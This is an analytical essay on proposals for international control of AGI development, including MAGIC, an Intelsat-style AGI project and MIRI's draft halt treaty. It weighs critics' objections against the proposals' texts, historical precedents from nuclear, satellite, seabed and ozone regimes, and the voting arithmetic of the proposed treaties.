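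Readers who replied to MacAskill and Hadshar wanted to disperse control further. One argued that global institutions should survive many simultaneous failures, and that a democratic coalition could fail all at once if the same political faction won power in several member countries. Another proposed training AI on many small computers with different owners. That would make it harder for anyone to own the resulting AI, but also harder for inspectors to find a dangerous training run, so MIRI's draft treaty restricts research on such methods.

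#### What each side has to assume

| Question | Several developers restrain one another if | The first project decides what follows if |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does AI improve once it does the research? | Progress speeds up modestly | Progress becomes many times faster |
| How long does the fast progress last? | Shortages of chips, power or experiments soon slow it down | It lasts until the leader has superintelligence |
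| How large is the lead? | Rivals are weeks or a few months behind, or can buy or copy the leader's systems | The leader has time to pull away before rivals reach AGI |
| Does the leader need outsiders? | Suppliers can withhold chips and power | It already has what it needs, or can take it |
| Can governments respond? | They notice early and limit the leader's power | They act too late, or one of them runs the leading project |

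Nobody knows whether competition between developers would stop any one of them from taking control. The leading developers are now a few months apart, which makes this more likely if progress speeds up modestly but would give little protection if progress became ten times faster. If competition would keep power divided, a monopoly on AGI development would create a concentration of power that might have been avoided. If it would not, the present course also leads to a single ruler, and a coalition of governments could leave power less concentrated.

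Governments could try to stop any one developer from getting far ahead. Forethought suggests making the leader sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If a leading company's computing power grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a tenfold increase takes about eleven months, so the rule would allow a longer lead than most developers have now. If progress became ten times faster, the permitted lead would shrink to about a month, but a month could by then be decisive. The leader would also have to sell systems that might be dangerous in the wrong hands.

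Forethought also suggests keeping several companies but requiring them to get approval from a central body before training a significantly more capable model. The body could hold back a company that was extending its lead, and it would have no AGI of its own. But its officials would decide which companies could advance and when, so the companies would have good reason to try to influence them.

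## What critics read in the proposals and what the texts say

Critics of international control of AGI tend to make four claims, though no proposal fits all of them: that the UN would run AI research, that a small group would make the decisions, that a few would keep the gains, and that the arrangement would be permanent.

The table compares the critics' claims with the MAGIC paper, MacAskill's plan for an Intelsat for AGI, MIRI's draft agreement, and the report that Jerome Glenn's panel wrote for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly. "Stated" means the text contains the claim, and "implied" means the claim follows from other terms. "Left open" means the text doesn't settle the matter. "Contradicted" means only that the text promises the opposite, and that promise could fail.

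| Claim | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | MIRI's draft | Glenn's panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The UN would run AI research | Left open: a new treaty body with no stated link to the UN | Contradicted: a UN-led project is a separate alternative | Contradicted: the most advanced work stops, and the UN is not in charge | Left open: joint research facilities are possible, but nobody is named to run them |
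| A small group would decide | Left open: no voting rule | Stated: the United States could carry most decisions alone | Stated: the council starts with two members | Left open: no voting rule |
| The gains would go to a few | Contradicted for members, implied for countries that stay out | Implied: nine founders hold 67% of the equity | Left open: no rule for sharing gains | Contradicted: benefits should be equitable, but there is no formula |
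| The arrangement would be permanent | Left open: no end date | Contradicted: the terms are interim | Stated in the treaty, contradicted in the accompanying paper | Left open: no duration given |

### What the designers concede

The claim about a small group has the most support, and MacAskill more or less agrees with it. In Forethought's proposal, he admits that his nine founding countries are "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". He is unhappy about this, but thinks such a group may be the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything. That reason supports having a small group more than it supports choosing these nine countries. A tenth founder from Africa or South America might have made secrets harder to keep, but the United States could still have kept its majority.

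The group in charge could include even fewer than nine countries, because the board of governors would include only those that had provided more than 1% of the investment. If the eight founders other than the United States split their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have roughly 0.2%, too little for a seat.

The founders would also receive most of the profits, although they have about 9% of the world's people. If every other country accepted the rules but bought no shares, those countries would divide 10% of the equity between them. The average person in a founding country would have a stake more than 60 times as large as that of the average person elsewhere. This comparison is a little unfair to the founders, because they would pay for their shares and the others would get theirs free.

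A less conspicuous term in the draft treaty may matter more, which is that it lists the ability to buy frontier chips among the benefits of membership. Frontier chips here means Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, or anything better. A country that accepted the rules without joining could pay to use the project's models, but apparently could not buy the hardware to run a good model of its own.

Scher and colleagues are equally open about MIRI's two-member council, whose powers they think reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities". Their comparison with the Board of Governors that oversees nuclear inspections is less convincing, because that board has 35 members. The council could invite governments of its choice to its discussions, but they could not vote. The United States and China would initially pay the whole regular budget, which would spare poorer members the cost but also remove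 the influence they might have had by threatening not to pay.

Critics who cite the amendment article in MIRI's treaty are right that it makes the council less accountable than the treaty's commentary suggests. Scher and colleagues write in the commentary that major revisions "require substantial support from the parties", but under the article an amendment takes effect as soon as the council's members agree, even if every other party objects.

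Scher and colleagues also concede that the agreement creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk". A government could, for example, use the tracking of researchers to harass scientists who criticised it. They suggest narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards, but only in general terms. They also note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, and restricts the publication of nuclear research. These precedents give no assurance that a government would use such powers with restraint.

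Scher and colleagues mainly reply that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. But a few people could rule through a superintelligence only if it obeyed them, and Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to build one that would. If they are right, the present course is more likely to end in extinction than in dictatorship. That would still support a halt, since extinction is worse, but the comparison of authoritarian risks would matter much less.

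Hausenloy and colleagues concede less about MAGIC. They promise to distribute its benefits "equitably among signatories", and they present it as more inclusive than today's companies because states that would otherwise be "sidelined in a technology race" could influence how AI develops. Yet they also foresee "narrow participation in the most advanced research". They criticize companies for developing AI behind closed doors, but MAGIC would also be closed to outsiders. If MAGIC selected none of a government's scientists, that government might know less about MAGIC's systems than it can learn about today's models by paying to use them.

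### How a panel's advice became a UN warning

None of the four texts assigns AI research to the UN. MIRI's draft, for example, mentions the UN Security Council mainly as a body to appeal to before using force. The belief that the UN plans to run AI research probably comes from a misreading, which press coverage of the report by Glenn's panel would have made easy.

The Millennium Project's May 2025 announcement accurately described the report as an expert panel's recommendations for the United Nations. The title page of the Millennium Project's Portuguese translation, *Governança da Transição para a Inteligência Artificial Geral* (2025), describes it as a report for the Council of Presidents.

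News outlets shortened this to "the UN". *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*, a story by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, opens by saying that the United Nations has warned about AGI. It names the Council but doesn't explain that its members are former presidents, and it lists the panel's ideas without mentioning the panel. It then turns to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had called for a "CERN for AGI", along with a body to monitor unsafe projects and a "technical UN" through which many countries would help decide how to use AGI. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the UN wanted to build AGI in its own laboratory.

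Madhyamam Online's *AI nearing human-like intelligence* and Oneindia opened in much the same way. Radiance News (2025) departed further from the report. The panel had asked for a special session of the General Assembly to discuss AGI, but Radiance News wrote that the session was to lay down global protocols. It also described the proposed convention on AGI as one on "AGI Ethics". NDTV quotes the report as warning that AGI "could autonomously execute harmful actions", while Radiance News quotes what looks like the same passage as saying that AGI "can independently make decisions". Each change is small, but together they turn a request for a debate into something closer to a plan for global rules.

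The Council has much less authority than these stories suggest. David Wood, writing on dw2, compares it to Britain's House of Lords, but the Lords can at least delay a law. In 2009 Saint Lucia, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine asked the General Assembly to give the Council observer status, which would have let it take part in the Assembly's work without voting. Some governments objected that the Council was not an intergovernmental organisation and did not qualify, and the sponsors withdrew the request, according to the United Nations' *Observer status in the General Assembly for the Council of Presidents*.

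The Council's papers can still look official. Fourteen former presidents attended the April 2025 meeting in Bratislava where the panel presented its report. The meeting's declaration, the United Nations' *Bratislava Declaration of the Council of Presidents* (2025), entered the UN's records as an attachment to a letter from Slovakia. A UN document number on such a text shows that a member state submitted it, not that the UN agrees with it. According to The Millennium Project's *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), the AGI report came up later that year at a Council dinner for the Assembly's new president, Annalena Baerbock, along with UN reform and the choice of the next secretary-general.

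The headlines had some basis, since former Assembly presidents did convene the panel and the report does ask the UN to act. But the UN had no single view on a new AI agency. Guterres had said he would react favourably to one, according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*. His own advisers declined to recommend one, and Glenn's panel asked only for a feasibility study. None of them had decided to create an agency, so it would be wrong to say that "the UN" had.

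Advocates can also make their own proposals unclear. Miotti presented MAGIC to *Time* readers in 2023 in *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*. The essay proposed taking AGI away from private firms and giving it to "an international organization", and it mentioned that Guterres wanted a new institution for AI. It also called MAGIC "Multilateral", which suggests UN diplomacy, where the paper says "Multinational". A reader might well think of the UN, although Miotti asked the United States and Britain to start the project. The essay also doesn't mention that participation in the research would be narrow, which is one of the first things a government would need to know before joining.

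### What critics can infer from silence

Some of the critics' claims go beyond the texts without misreading them. If a proposal doesn't include a voting rule, for example, critics have to guess who would hold the votes, and it is reasonable for them to consider the worst plausible answer.

An omission is more likely to be deliberate in a detailed document. The MAGIC paper is only a few pages long, and Hausenloy and colleagues call it one possible scenario, so they may just not have worked out a voting rule. MIRI's draft has fifteen articles and is detailed enough to give a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, so the absence of any rule for sharing gains looks more like a choice.

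The treaty's preamble includes the aim of preserving access to the benefits of AI, and Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure as a possible reward for joining. But under the article on testing new models, a government would get access to a model it had not trained only if the owner agreed. Critics can fairly infer that a country without good models should not expect the treaty to provide any. The halt doesn't require this, however, because governments could add a fund or a right of access without weakening the limits on training.

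Hausenloy and colleagues describe MAGIC's burdens much more specifically than its benefits. They list biometric locks, prison sentences for leaks and export controls on outsiders, but promise only "the creation of a mechanism" to distribute the gains. As a precedent, they cite TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which they say helped developing countries obtain and produce medicines. The choice is unfortunate because TRIPS also required most members to grant patents on medicines, which kept many prices high. Critics have good reason to doubt that the gains would be distributed "equitably" until someone specifies a formula for dividing them.

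The phrase about narrow participation concerns which scientists would do the research, so it supports a weaker conclusion than critics might draw. A hundred governments could each have a vote over a laboratory that employed scientists from only ten of their countries. But most of those governments would have to rely on what those scientists told them, and their votes on whether to train a more powerful model would be worth less if they could not check whether the last one was safe.

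Glenn's panel wants the UN convention to provide for a range of measures, including "joint research facilities for higher-risk AGI", and lists advancing alignment research among the purposes of UN governance. It doesn't say who would own or direct the facilities. A reader can fairly infer that a convention might one day lead to a shared laboratory, but not that nobody else could then build AGI, because the panel proposes no monopoly.

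A public statement in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely, along with strong public support. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked how anyone could prove that superintelligence was safe without building it. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he inferred that the ban would need a "sanctioned venue and institution" for the work, and that this would hand the technology to governments that already have armies and police. The one-sentence statement mentions no such institution.

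Ball's conclusion doesn't follow from a ban alone. Many countries forbid human reproductive cloning without running a laboratory to attempt it. But those laws don't generally promise to lapse once someone proves the technique safe, and a ban that does needs someone to supply the proof. Researchers might be able to do that by studying weaker models. Still, Ball seems to have been at least partly right, because in MIRI's draft, published the following month, Scher and colleagues include "a globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for lifting the halt.

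### Where the two sides predict different things

Some disagreements are about how governments and officials would behave, so they would remain even if everyone read the texts carefully and the designers filled every gap.

Glenn's panel wants a convention with "flexible protocols", so that governments can respond as AI changes. Supporters see flexibility as a way to avoid rules that are out of date before they take effect. Critics who expect international bodies to gather power will see it as a way to add stronger controls later. The American government seems to take the second view. In a 2025 statement that mostly concerned military AI, the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and repeated its complaint about centralised control. That complaint badly exaggerated the UN's power at the time, because no UN body could stop anyone from training a model,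 but it is arguable as a forecast of what a convention might become.

The American position also depends on a judgement about how serious the danger is. CSIS notes that Kratsios dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation". Someone who believes that will think even a modest new agency has too much power, and better drafting of the proposals is unlikely to change their mind.

The claim that control would be permanent depends most on predictions. MIRI's treaty has "unlimited duration", but Scher and colleagues do not mean it to last for ever. They point out that treaties without an end date do end, as when the United States left the intermediate-range nuclear missile treaty in 2019. That example offers little reassurance to a smaller country, because the United States did not have to surrender its missile industry before leaving, whereas a country would lose its large chip clusters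 under MIRI's exit terms.

The conditions for ending the halt could also multiply. Scher and colleagues think leaders may first want safe methods for building superintelligence, and may also want to solve or reduce the problems AI creates for employment, the distribution of power and international stability. These are sensible goals, but governments rarely agree that they have solved unemployment, and an official who preferred to keep the controls could always find one problem that needed more time. Scher and colleagues expect a halt might last for decades even if everyone acts in good faith.

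MacAskill sets a deadline for replacing his project's interim terms, and one of his aims is to avoid "locking in major decisions" where possible. But the draft treaty does not provide for a failure to agree on new terms. If the old terms simply continued, the United States could keep its 52% of the votes by rejecting every new offer. If they lapsed, the project would lose its legal basis while it still owned AGI, and whoever physically held the computers would have a large advantage. Whether readers call the arrangement temporary or permanent will depend on whether they expect powerful countries to honour such deadlines or to stall. People on both sides can cite the same sentence of the treaty, so a more useful guide is what founding members of other international bodies did when their own interim terms ran out.

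## Whether earlier international regimes entrenched their founders

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled his plan, began with interim rules that gave the United States most of the votes. The United States later gave up that majority, which supports the view that a founder's advantage can be temporary. Critics of that view can point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five countries have kept a special status since 1970.

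### Intelsat's interim deal

In the early 1960s the United States was far enough ahead in communications satellites to build a worldwide system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States chose an international system mainly to win over developing countries during the Cold War, but also to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a network that served only rich countries. In August 1964 the United States signed an interim agreement with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries.

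Votes depended on each member's expected use of the system, so the United States started with 60.1% of the vote. Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17% between them, and the American share could never fall below 50.5%. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had set up for the purpose, ran the satellites.

The other members received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technology. They also had some influence over 14 kinds of important decision, which needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American share. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so the United States also needed some European support. If a dispute over a budget, contract or launch lasted more than 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5%, and the United States could then win with those three countries alone. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

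The allies' most valuable gain was a promise of permanent terms. The interim agreement obliged the US government to convene a conference to negotiate them, and the members hoped to have them in force by the start of 1970. Talks began in February 1969, but the new agreement took effect only in February 1973. It ended an American majority that had lasted eight and a half years by capping the US vote at 40%, however much the country used the system. It also created an assembly in which every country had one vote, and required COMSAT to hand over management by 1979.

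American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible. But everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position in the later talks. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to make such a bargain over AGI if it expected its lead to grow.

Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade. It then lost business to domestic satellites, regional systems such as Eutelsat and finally fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001. Competition therefore did at least as much as the 1973 agreement to limit American control, but MacAskill's project would forbid competitors. Votes in the project would also depend on equity rather than use, so the American share would stay at 52% even if other countries came to use AGI far more than Americans did.

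Developing countries had no part in the 1964 talks on Intelsat. The United States kept the UN out because it expected most UN members to want one vote per country. But developing countries could join later, and they benefited from a rule that Intelsat charge every country the same prices. When competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor ones too.

### Why the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan

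America's allies could tolerate a temporary American majority in a satellite company. The Soviet Union faced a more dangerous choice in 1946, when the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put them under international control.

Advisers including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, drafted the original plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They thought inspections alone would fail, because a country needs much the same materials and plants for nuclear power as for a bomb. A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would therefore control the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could operate safer reactors under licence. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, notes that inspectors would not have to work out what a secret plant was for, because its existence would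 already break the rules. MAGIC's ban would share this advantage.

The advisers also wanted to spread the Authority's plants among several countries, so that no country would gain by seizing them or be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. But the United States would have continued its own atomic work until the Authority was in place, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

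Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it harsher. In June 1946 he demanded swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and he wanted to stop members of the Security Council from vetoing that punishment. His plan would also begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the plan, losing little. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its secret scientific progress and its secret uranium supplies, and the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

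The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first big risk. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would destroy all their atomic bombs within three months of an agreement taking effect, and a system of control would follow.

Gromyko also argued that an international owner of mines and plants would interfere in countries' internal affairs. The UN commission handling the talks tried to meet this objection in 1947. According to Wu, it proposed that the agency hold nuclear materials as a trustee for all members, and that the treaty set the principles for distributing plants and stockpiles. Inspectors would have needed a warrant or special consent for some searches. These were sensible limits on the agency's officials, but the Soviet Union still refused.

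The Soviet Union opposed the Baruch Plan partly because it feared the plan would entrench the United States. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned it as a device for keeping the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) writes that Stalin would not accept a plan that might have locked in the American advantage, even briefly. But in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think he was unlikely to accept any form of international control. Many American officials didn't want to give up the bomb either.

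In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for a report based largely on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote gave Moscow good reason to expect it would be outnumbered in an Authority where it had no veto. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb, ending the four-year American monopoly. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

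Because the Authority never existed, nobody knows whether the United States would have dominated it. The episode is better evidence about which countries would join such a regime. A rival that can build the technology itself has little reason to accept years of inferiority, particularly if the leading country can withdraw. MIRI's draft treaty handles this problem better than the Baruch Plan did, since it gives China the same veto as the United States.

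Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial measures. Governments turned to partial measures for nuclear energy. They created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, which inspects nuclear sites but does not own the world's uranium, and a decade later negotiated a treaty to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

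### Five permanent nuclear powers

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, a country counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all done so by the end of 1964, and no other country can ever qualify. Other countries that joined had to promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they were to have access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear states promised to pursue disarmament. The treaty now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*.

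The five can also protect their position by blocking amendments to the treaty, which need the consent of all five. The other members had their best chance to bargain in 1995, when the treaty's original 25-year term ran out. They could have renewed it for a fixed period and demanded progress on disarmament before the next renewal, but they agreed to extend it indefinitely.

In exchange, the nuclear states promised to help complete a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, begin talks on ending the production of material for bombs, and support a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Governments finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never taken effect, partly because the US Senate rejected it. The talks on bomb material have produced no treaty. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement at a review conference because of a dispute over the Middle East plan.

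The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, but none of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers has given up its weapons. The United States and Russia made most of the cuts, largely through agreements with each other, and the last treaty limiting their arsenals expired in February 2026.

In May 2026 the NPT review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. The United States insisted on criticising Iran, while Iran objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international safeguards. Chatham House, in *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), also blames the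 five nuclear states for resisting serious disarmament talks. IPS News reports that the final draft had already weakened much of the language on these states' obligations. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, describes how the parties were still divided six months later over disarmament, the spread of weapons and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

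Frustrated with the five, other governments adopted a treaty in 2017 that bans nuclear weapons altogether. About a hundred countries have signed or joined it, which makes their objection clear, but they cannot make a nuclear state disarm.

Some countries did better by staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years* lists India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and South Sudan as outside the treaty, and all but South Sudan have nuclear weapons. India lost access to much foreign nuclear technology after its first test in 1974. In 2008 the main exporting countries exempted India from their restrictions, so it regained that access without giving up its weapons.

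The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the clearest case of entrenchment among the precedents, but it also benefited the countries without nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. A country that renounced nuclear weapons was therefore less likely to face a neighbour that had them, and many members would probably still prefer this unequal treaty to none.

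### Votes without technology

Developing countries had much more say in the rules for mining the deep seabed. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating the ocean floor beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind. Only a few industrial countries had companies that might be able to mine it, but developing countries were the majority in the negotiations that produced the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention.

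The convention created the International Seabed Authority with its own mining company, the Enterprise. A private company that wanted to mine would have to propose two sites of equal value, and the Authority would reserve one of them for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Private miners would also have to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair terms, and governments would help pay for the Enterprise's first mine. Production limits would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

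The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the convention. By late 1993 enough countries had ratified it to bring it into force a year later, but nearly all of them were developing countries without the money or technology to make the system work. In 1994 governments adopted a new agreement that removed most of what the industrial countries disliked.

| Promise of 1982 | After the 1994 agreement |
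|---|---|
| Private miners must sell their technology to the Enterprise | No such duty; the Enterprise must buy it on the open market or find partners |
| Governments pay for the first Enterprise mine | No such duty; the Enterprise starts with joint ventures |
| Limits on production protect mines on land | No limits of this kind |
| A review conference can change the mining system by a three-quarters vote, even for countries that object | No such power |
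| The council reserves a seat for the largest consumer of the minerals | The council reserves a seat for the country that had the largest economy in 1994, the United States, if it joins |

The common heritage principle and the reserved sites survived. But the United States has still not joined, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law. By then the Authority had issued about 30 contracts for exploration and none for commercial mining, so developing countries had no profits to share.

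The seabed regime didn't entrench its founders, which were mostly poor countries whose power came from their votes. They made concessions to countries that could do without the regime. The same could happen with a UN convention on AGI if a majority voted for generous benefit sharing and the countries with the chips and AI companies refused to join. Those countries could then offer to sign a weaker version.

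COVAX, the international programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, relied on money and goodwill. It began in 2020 and aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to cover a fifth of each participating country's population. Rich countries helped fund it but also bought vaccines directly from manufacturers, so COVAX had to wait longer for doses. In March 2021 India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, restricted exports to deal with its own outbreak.

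COVAX delivered its billionth dose in January 2022, when it should have delivered twice as many. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had supplied nearly two billion doses to 146 countries and territories. About 57% of people in the lower-income countries it supported had received two doses, compared with 67% worldwide. This was a substantial achievement, and the gap between rich and poor countries narrowed considerably. But a vaccine is most useful before people catch the disease, and many poor countries waited through the deadliest year of the pandemic. Late access to AGI could also be worth less, if the countries that had it first used the delay to secure lasting advantages.

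### Regimes that shared control

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, gave other countries much better terms. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and aerosols, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. Rich countries had caused most of the damage, and they might also have benefited from the restrictions, since their companies were the most likely to develop substitutes.

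The original Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999 and gave developing countries ten more years to comply. Its voting rules favoured large users. If members couldn't agree on stricter limits, a two-thirds majority could impose them only if it accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption.

China and India would not join on these terms. CFCs are easy to make, and if the two countries had put cheap CFC refrigerators in hundreds of millions of homes, they could have undone much of the progress elsewhere. In London in 1990, governments agreed to create a fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes. They also replaced the consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities of developing and developed countries. The committee that runs the fund has seven members from each group.

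The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for supporters of international control, because within three years its founders paid other countries and gave them an equal share in decisions. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every country has now joined. The protocol's fund for developing countries has received more than $4 billion, and members have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the protocol controls. The founders' companies profited from substitutes, but China later became the largest producer of the main replacement gases.

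CERN, Hogarth's model for the Island, has treated newcomers fairly from the start. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954, and it now has 25 members. Each member has one vote on its council, although richer members pay more. Its convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. In 1993 it let everyone use the software behind the World Wide Web for free.

CERN's founders gained a laboratory on their own continent, with jobs and contracts, but no power over other countries. CERN is therefore weak evidence about an AGI monopoly. Sharing was easy because particle physics has few immediate commercial or military uses. Politics has also limited cooperation at CERN, which ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

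### Why some founders gave up power

The table compares how easily founders could keep their advantage in each case.

| Regime | Did the original terms change? | What leverage did others have? | Was the technology or product easy to copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Yes, as the interim agreement required | Growing: Europe was learning to build satellites | No, but it became easier |
| Baruch Plan | It never took effect | Strong: the Soviet Union could build its own bomb | No, but a great power could do it in four years |
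| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes, but only to make it permanent | Weak, except for countries ready to build a bomb | No, because bomb material is hard to make |
| Seabed regime | Yes, before any mining began | Strong for countries with technology, weak for the majority | No, because minerals cannot be copied |
| COVAX | No | Weak: few poor countries could make vaccines | No, because production takes skill and special factories |
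| Montreal Protocol | Yes, within three years | Strong: China and India could make CFCs | Yes |
| CERN | The voting rule did not need to | Moderate: other countries could do their own physics | Yes for the results, no for the machines |

Intelsat and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both had a deadline, but a deadline alone did little for countries outside the leading group. By 1973 America's allies in Intelsat were in a stronger position than when they signed. By 1995, however, most countries without nuclear weapons wanted to keep the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had no better alternative. Intelsat's history is therefore only mildly reassuring about MacAskill's interim terms. The founders in his proposal would also have to renegotiate, but the result would depend on what the United States still needed from them five years after AGI.

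Countries gained most when they could undermine the founders' plans. China and India could threaten to keep making cheap refrigerators that used CFCs, whereas a poor country waiting for vaccines had no similar threat to make. A country with no AI industry would have similarly little leverage today. Its leverage would grow if training a dangerous model became cheap enough for it to do alone, or if it obtained the weights of one. The AGI project's members would then have more reason both to pay for its cooperation and to punish it.

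### How AGI differs from the precedents

These are only seven cases, and most became precedents for AI because someone thought they supported an argument. Hogarth chose CERN because he wanted science without a profit motive, and MacAskill chose Intelsat because he wanted a plan that Washington might accept. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars have also drawn on aviation, climate science, health partnerships, financial standards and arms control. Some scholars want to combine features from several bodies. Another selection could give a different impression. Including the International Monetary Fund, for example, would help the critics' case, because the United States has been able to block its most important decisions since 1945.

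Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how the people involved made decisions instead of relying on the result. Their advice applies to all seven cases. For instance, studying how China and India bargained over CFCs is more useful than counting how many regimes turned out well.

Private companies build today's most capable AI, whereas the US government owned the atomic bombs it offered to give up in 1946. In the 1960s it also controlled all the country's rockets, so AT&T could not have launched a satellite network without its help. A president who wanted to share AGI would first have to buy it, regulate it or take it over. The Montreal Protocol is a closer precedent in this respect, because governments restricted products that private companies made. But those companies could sell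 substitute refrigerants, while an AI company under a halt might have nothing comparable to sell.

AGI's military effects could also differ from those of nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security. A country years behind can therefore still protect itself, as the Soviet Union eventually did. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop adding to a country's power, so a country that built AGI four years late might never restore the balance.

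Rendall and colleagues argue that plans for an AI monopoly face some of the same obstacles as the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans. But of the earlier technologies, only the bomb could have helped one state dominate all the others, as superintelligence might. Intelsat's satellites could not plan American negotiating strategy or replace the ground stations that other countries provided. AGI might do the equivalent of both. Earlier founders shared power mainly because they needed other countries, a need that AGI could remove before the interim terms ran out.

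## Whether voting rules, technical locks and benefit sharing could bind those in charge

A government that no longer needed its partners might still keep its promises to them if breaking those promises were hard enough. MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI is the best plan for testing this idea because it gives exact vote shares and adds technical locks in case a member ignores the votes.

### Counting the votes

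Forethought's draft treaty makes votes proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, countries in good standing 10% and other investors 23%. Ordinary decisions need more than half the votes, so the United States could pass or block any of them alone.

The draft's list of major decisions omits starting a training run, pausing one and changing the 10<sup>27</sup> limit, so these all appear to be ordinary decisions. The main argument for a monopoly was that it would be free to pause, yet the United States alone would decide whether it did. A "responsible scaling policy", presumably a set of safeguards for each level of ability, might force a pause. But two-thirds of the votes would have to approve the policy, and the draft has no fallback if members can't agree on one.

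Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and, in the main text of the plan, the consent of six of the nine founders. The United States could block any major decision, since all the other members together would hold only 48% of the votes. Enforcing the treaty is a major decision, so the other members could not punish the United States for breaking it.

If all nine founders agreed, they would have 67% of the vote, a third of a percentage point more than they needed, and could win without anyone else's support. They could probably still win if New Zealand voted against them, but if any other founder refused, the rest would need votes from outside the group.

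The rule that six founders must agree to a major decision protects the allies much better than their 15% of the votes does, because any four allies could block such a decision. Without the rule, which the draft treaty omits, the United States could get the further 14.7% of the votes it needs from countries that had bought shares, and overrule all eight allies.

The result also depends on which shares carry votes. Companies may buy shares but can't vote. Countries in good standing probably can't vote either, because the draft lists influence over decisions as an extra benefit of membership. However, it also says that votes follow equity. The table shows the possibilities, assuming that shares without votes are left out of the total.

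| Who buys the 23% | Do countries in good standing vote? | US share of votes | All nine founders' share | Could the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Yes | 52.0% | 67.0% | No |
| Governments | No | 57.8% | 74.4% | No |
| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | 87.0% | Yes |
| Companies | No | 77.6% | 100% | Yes |

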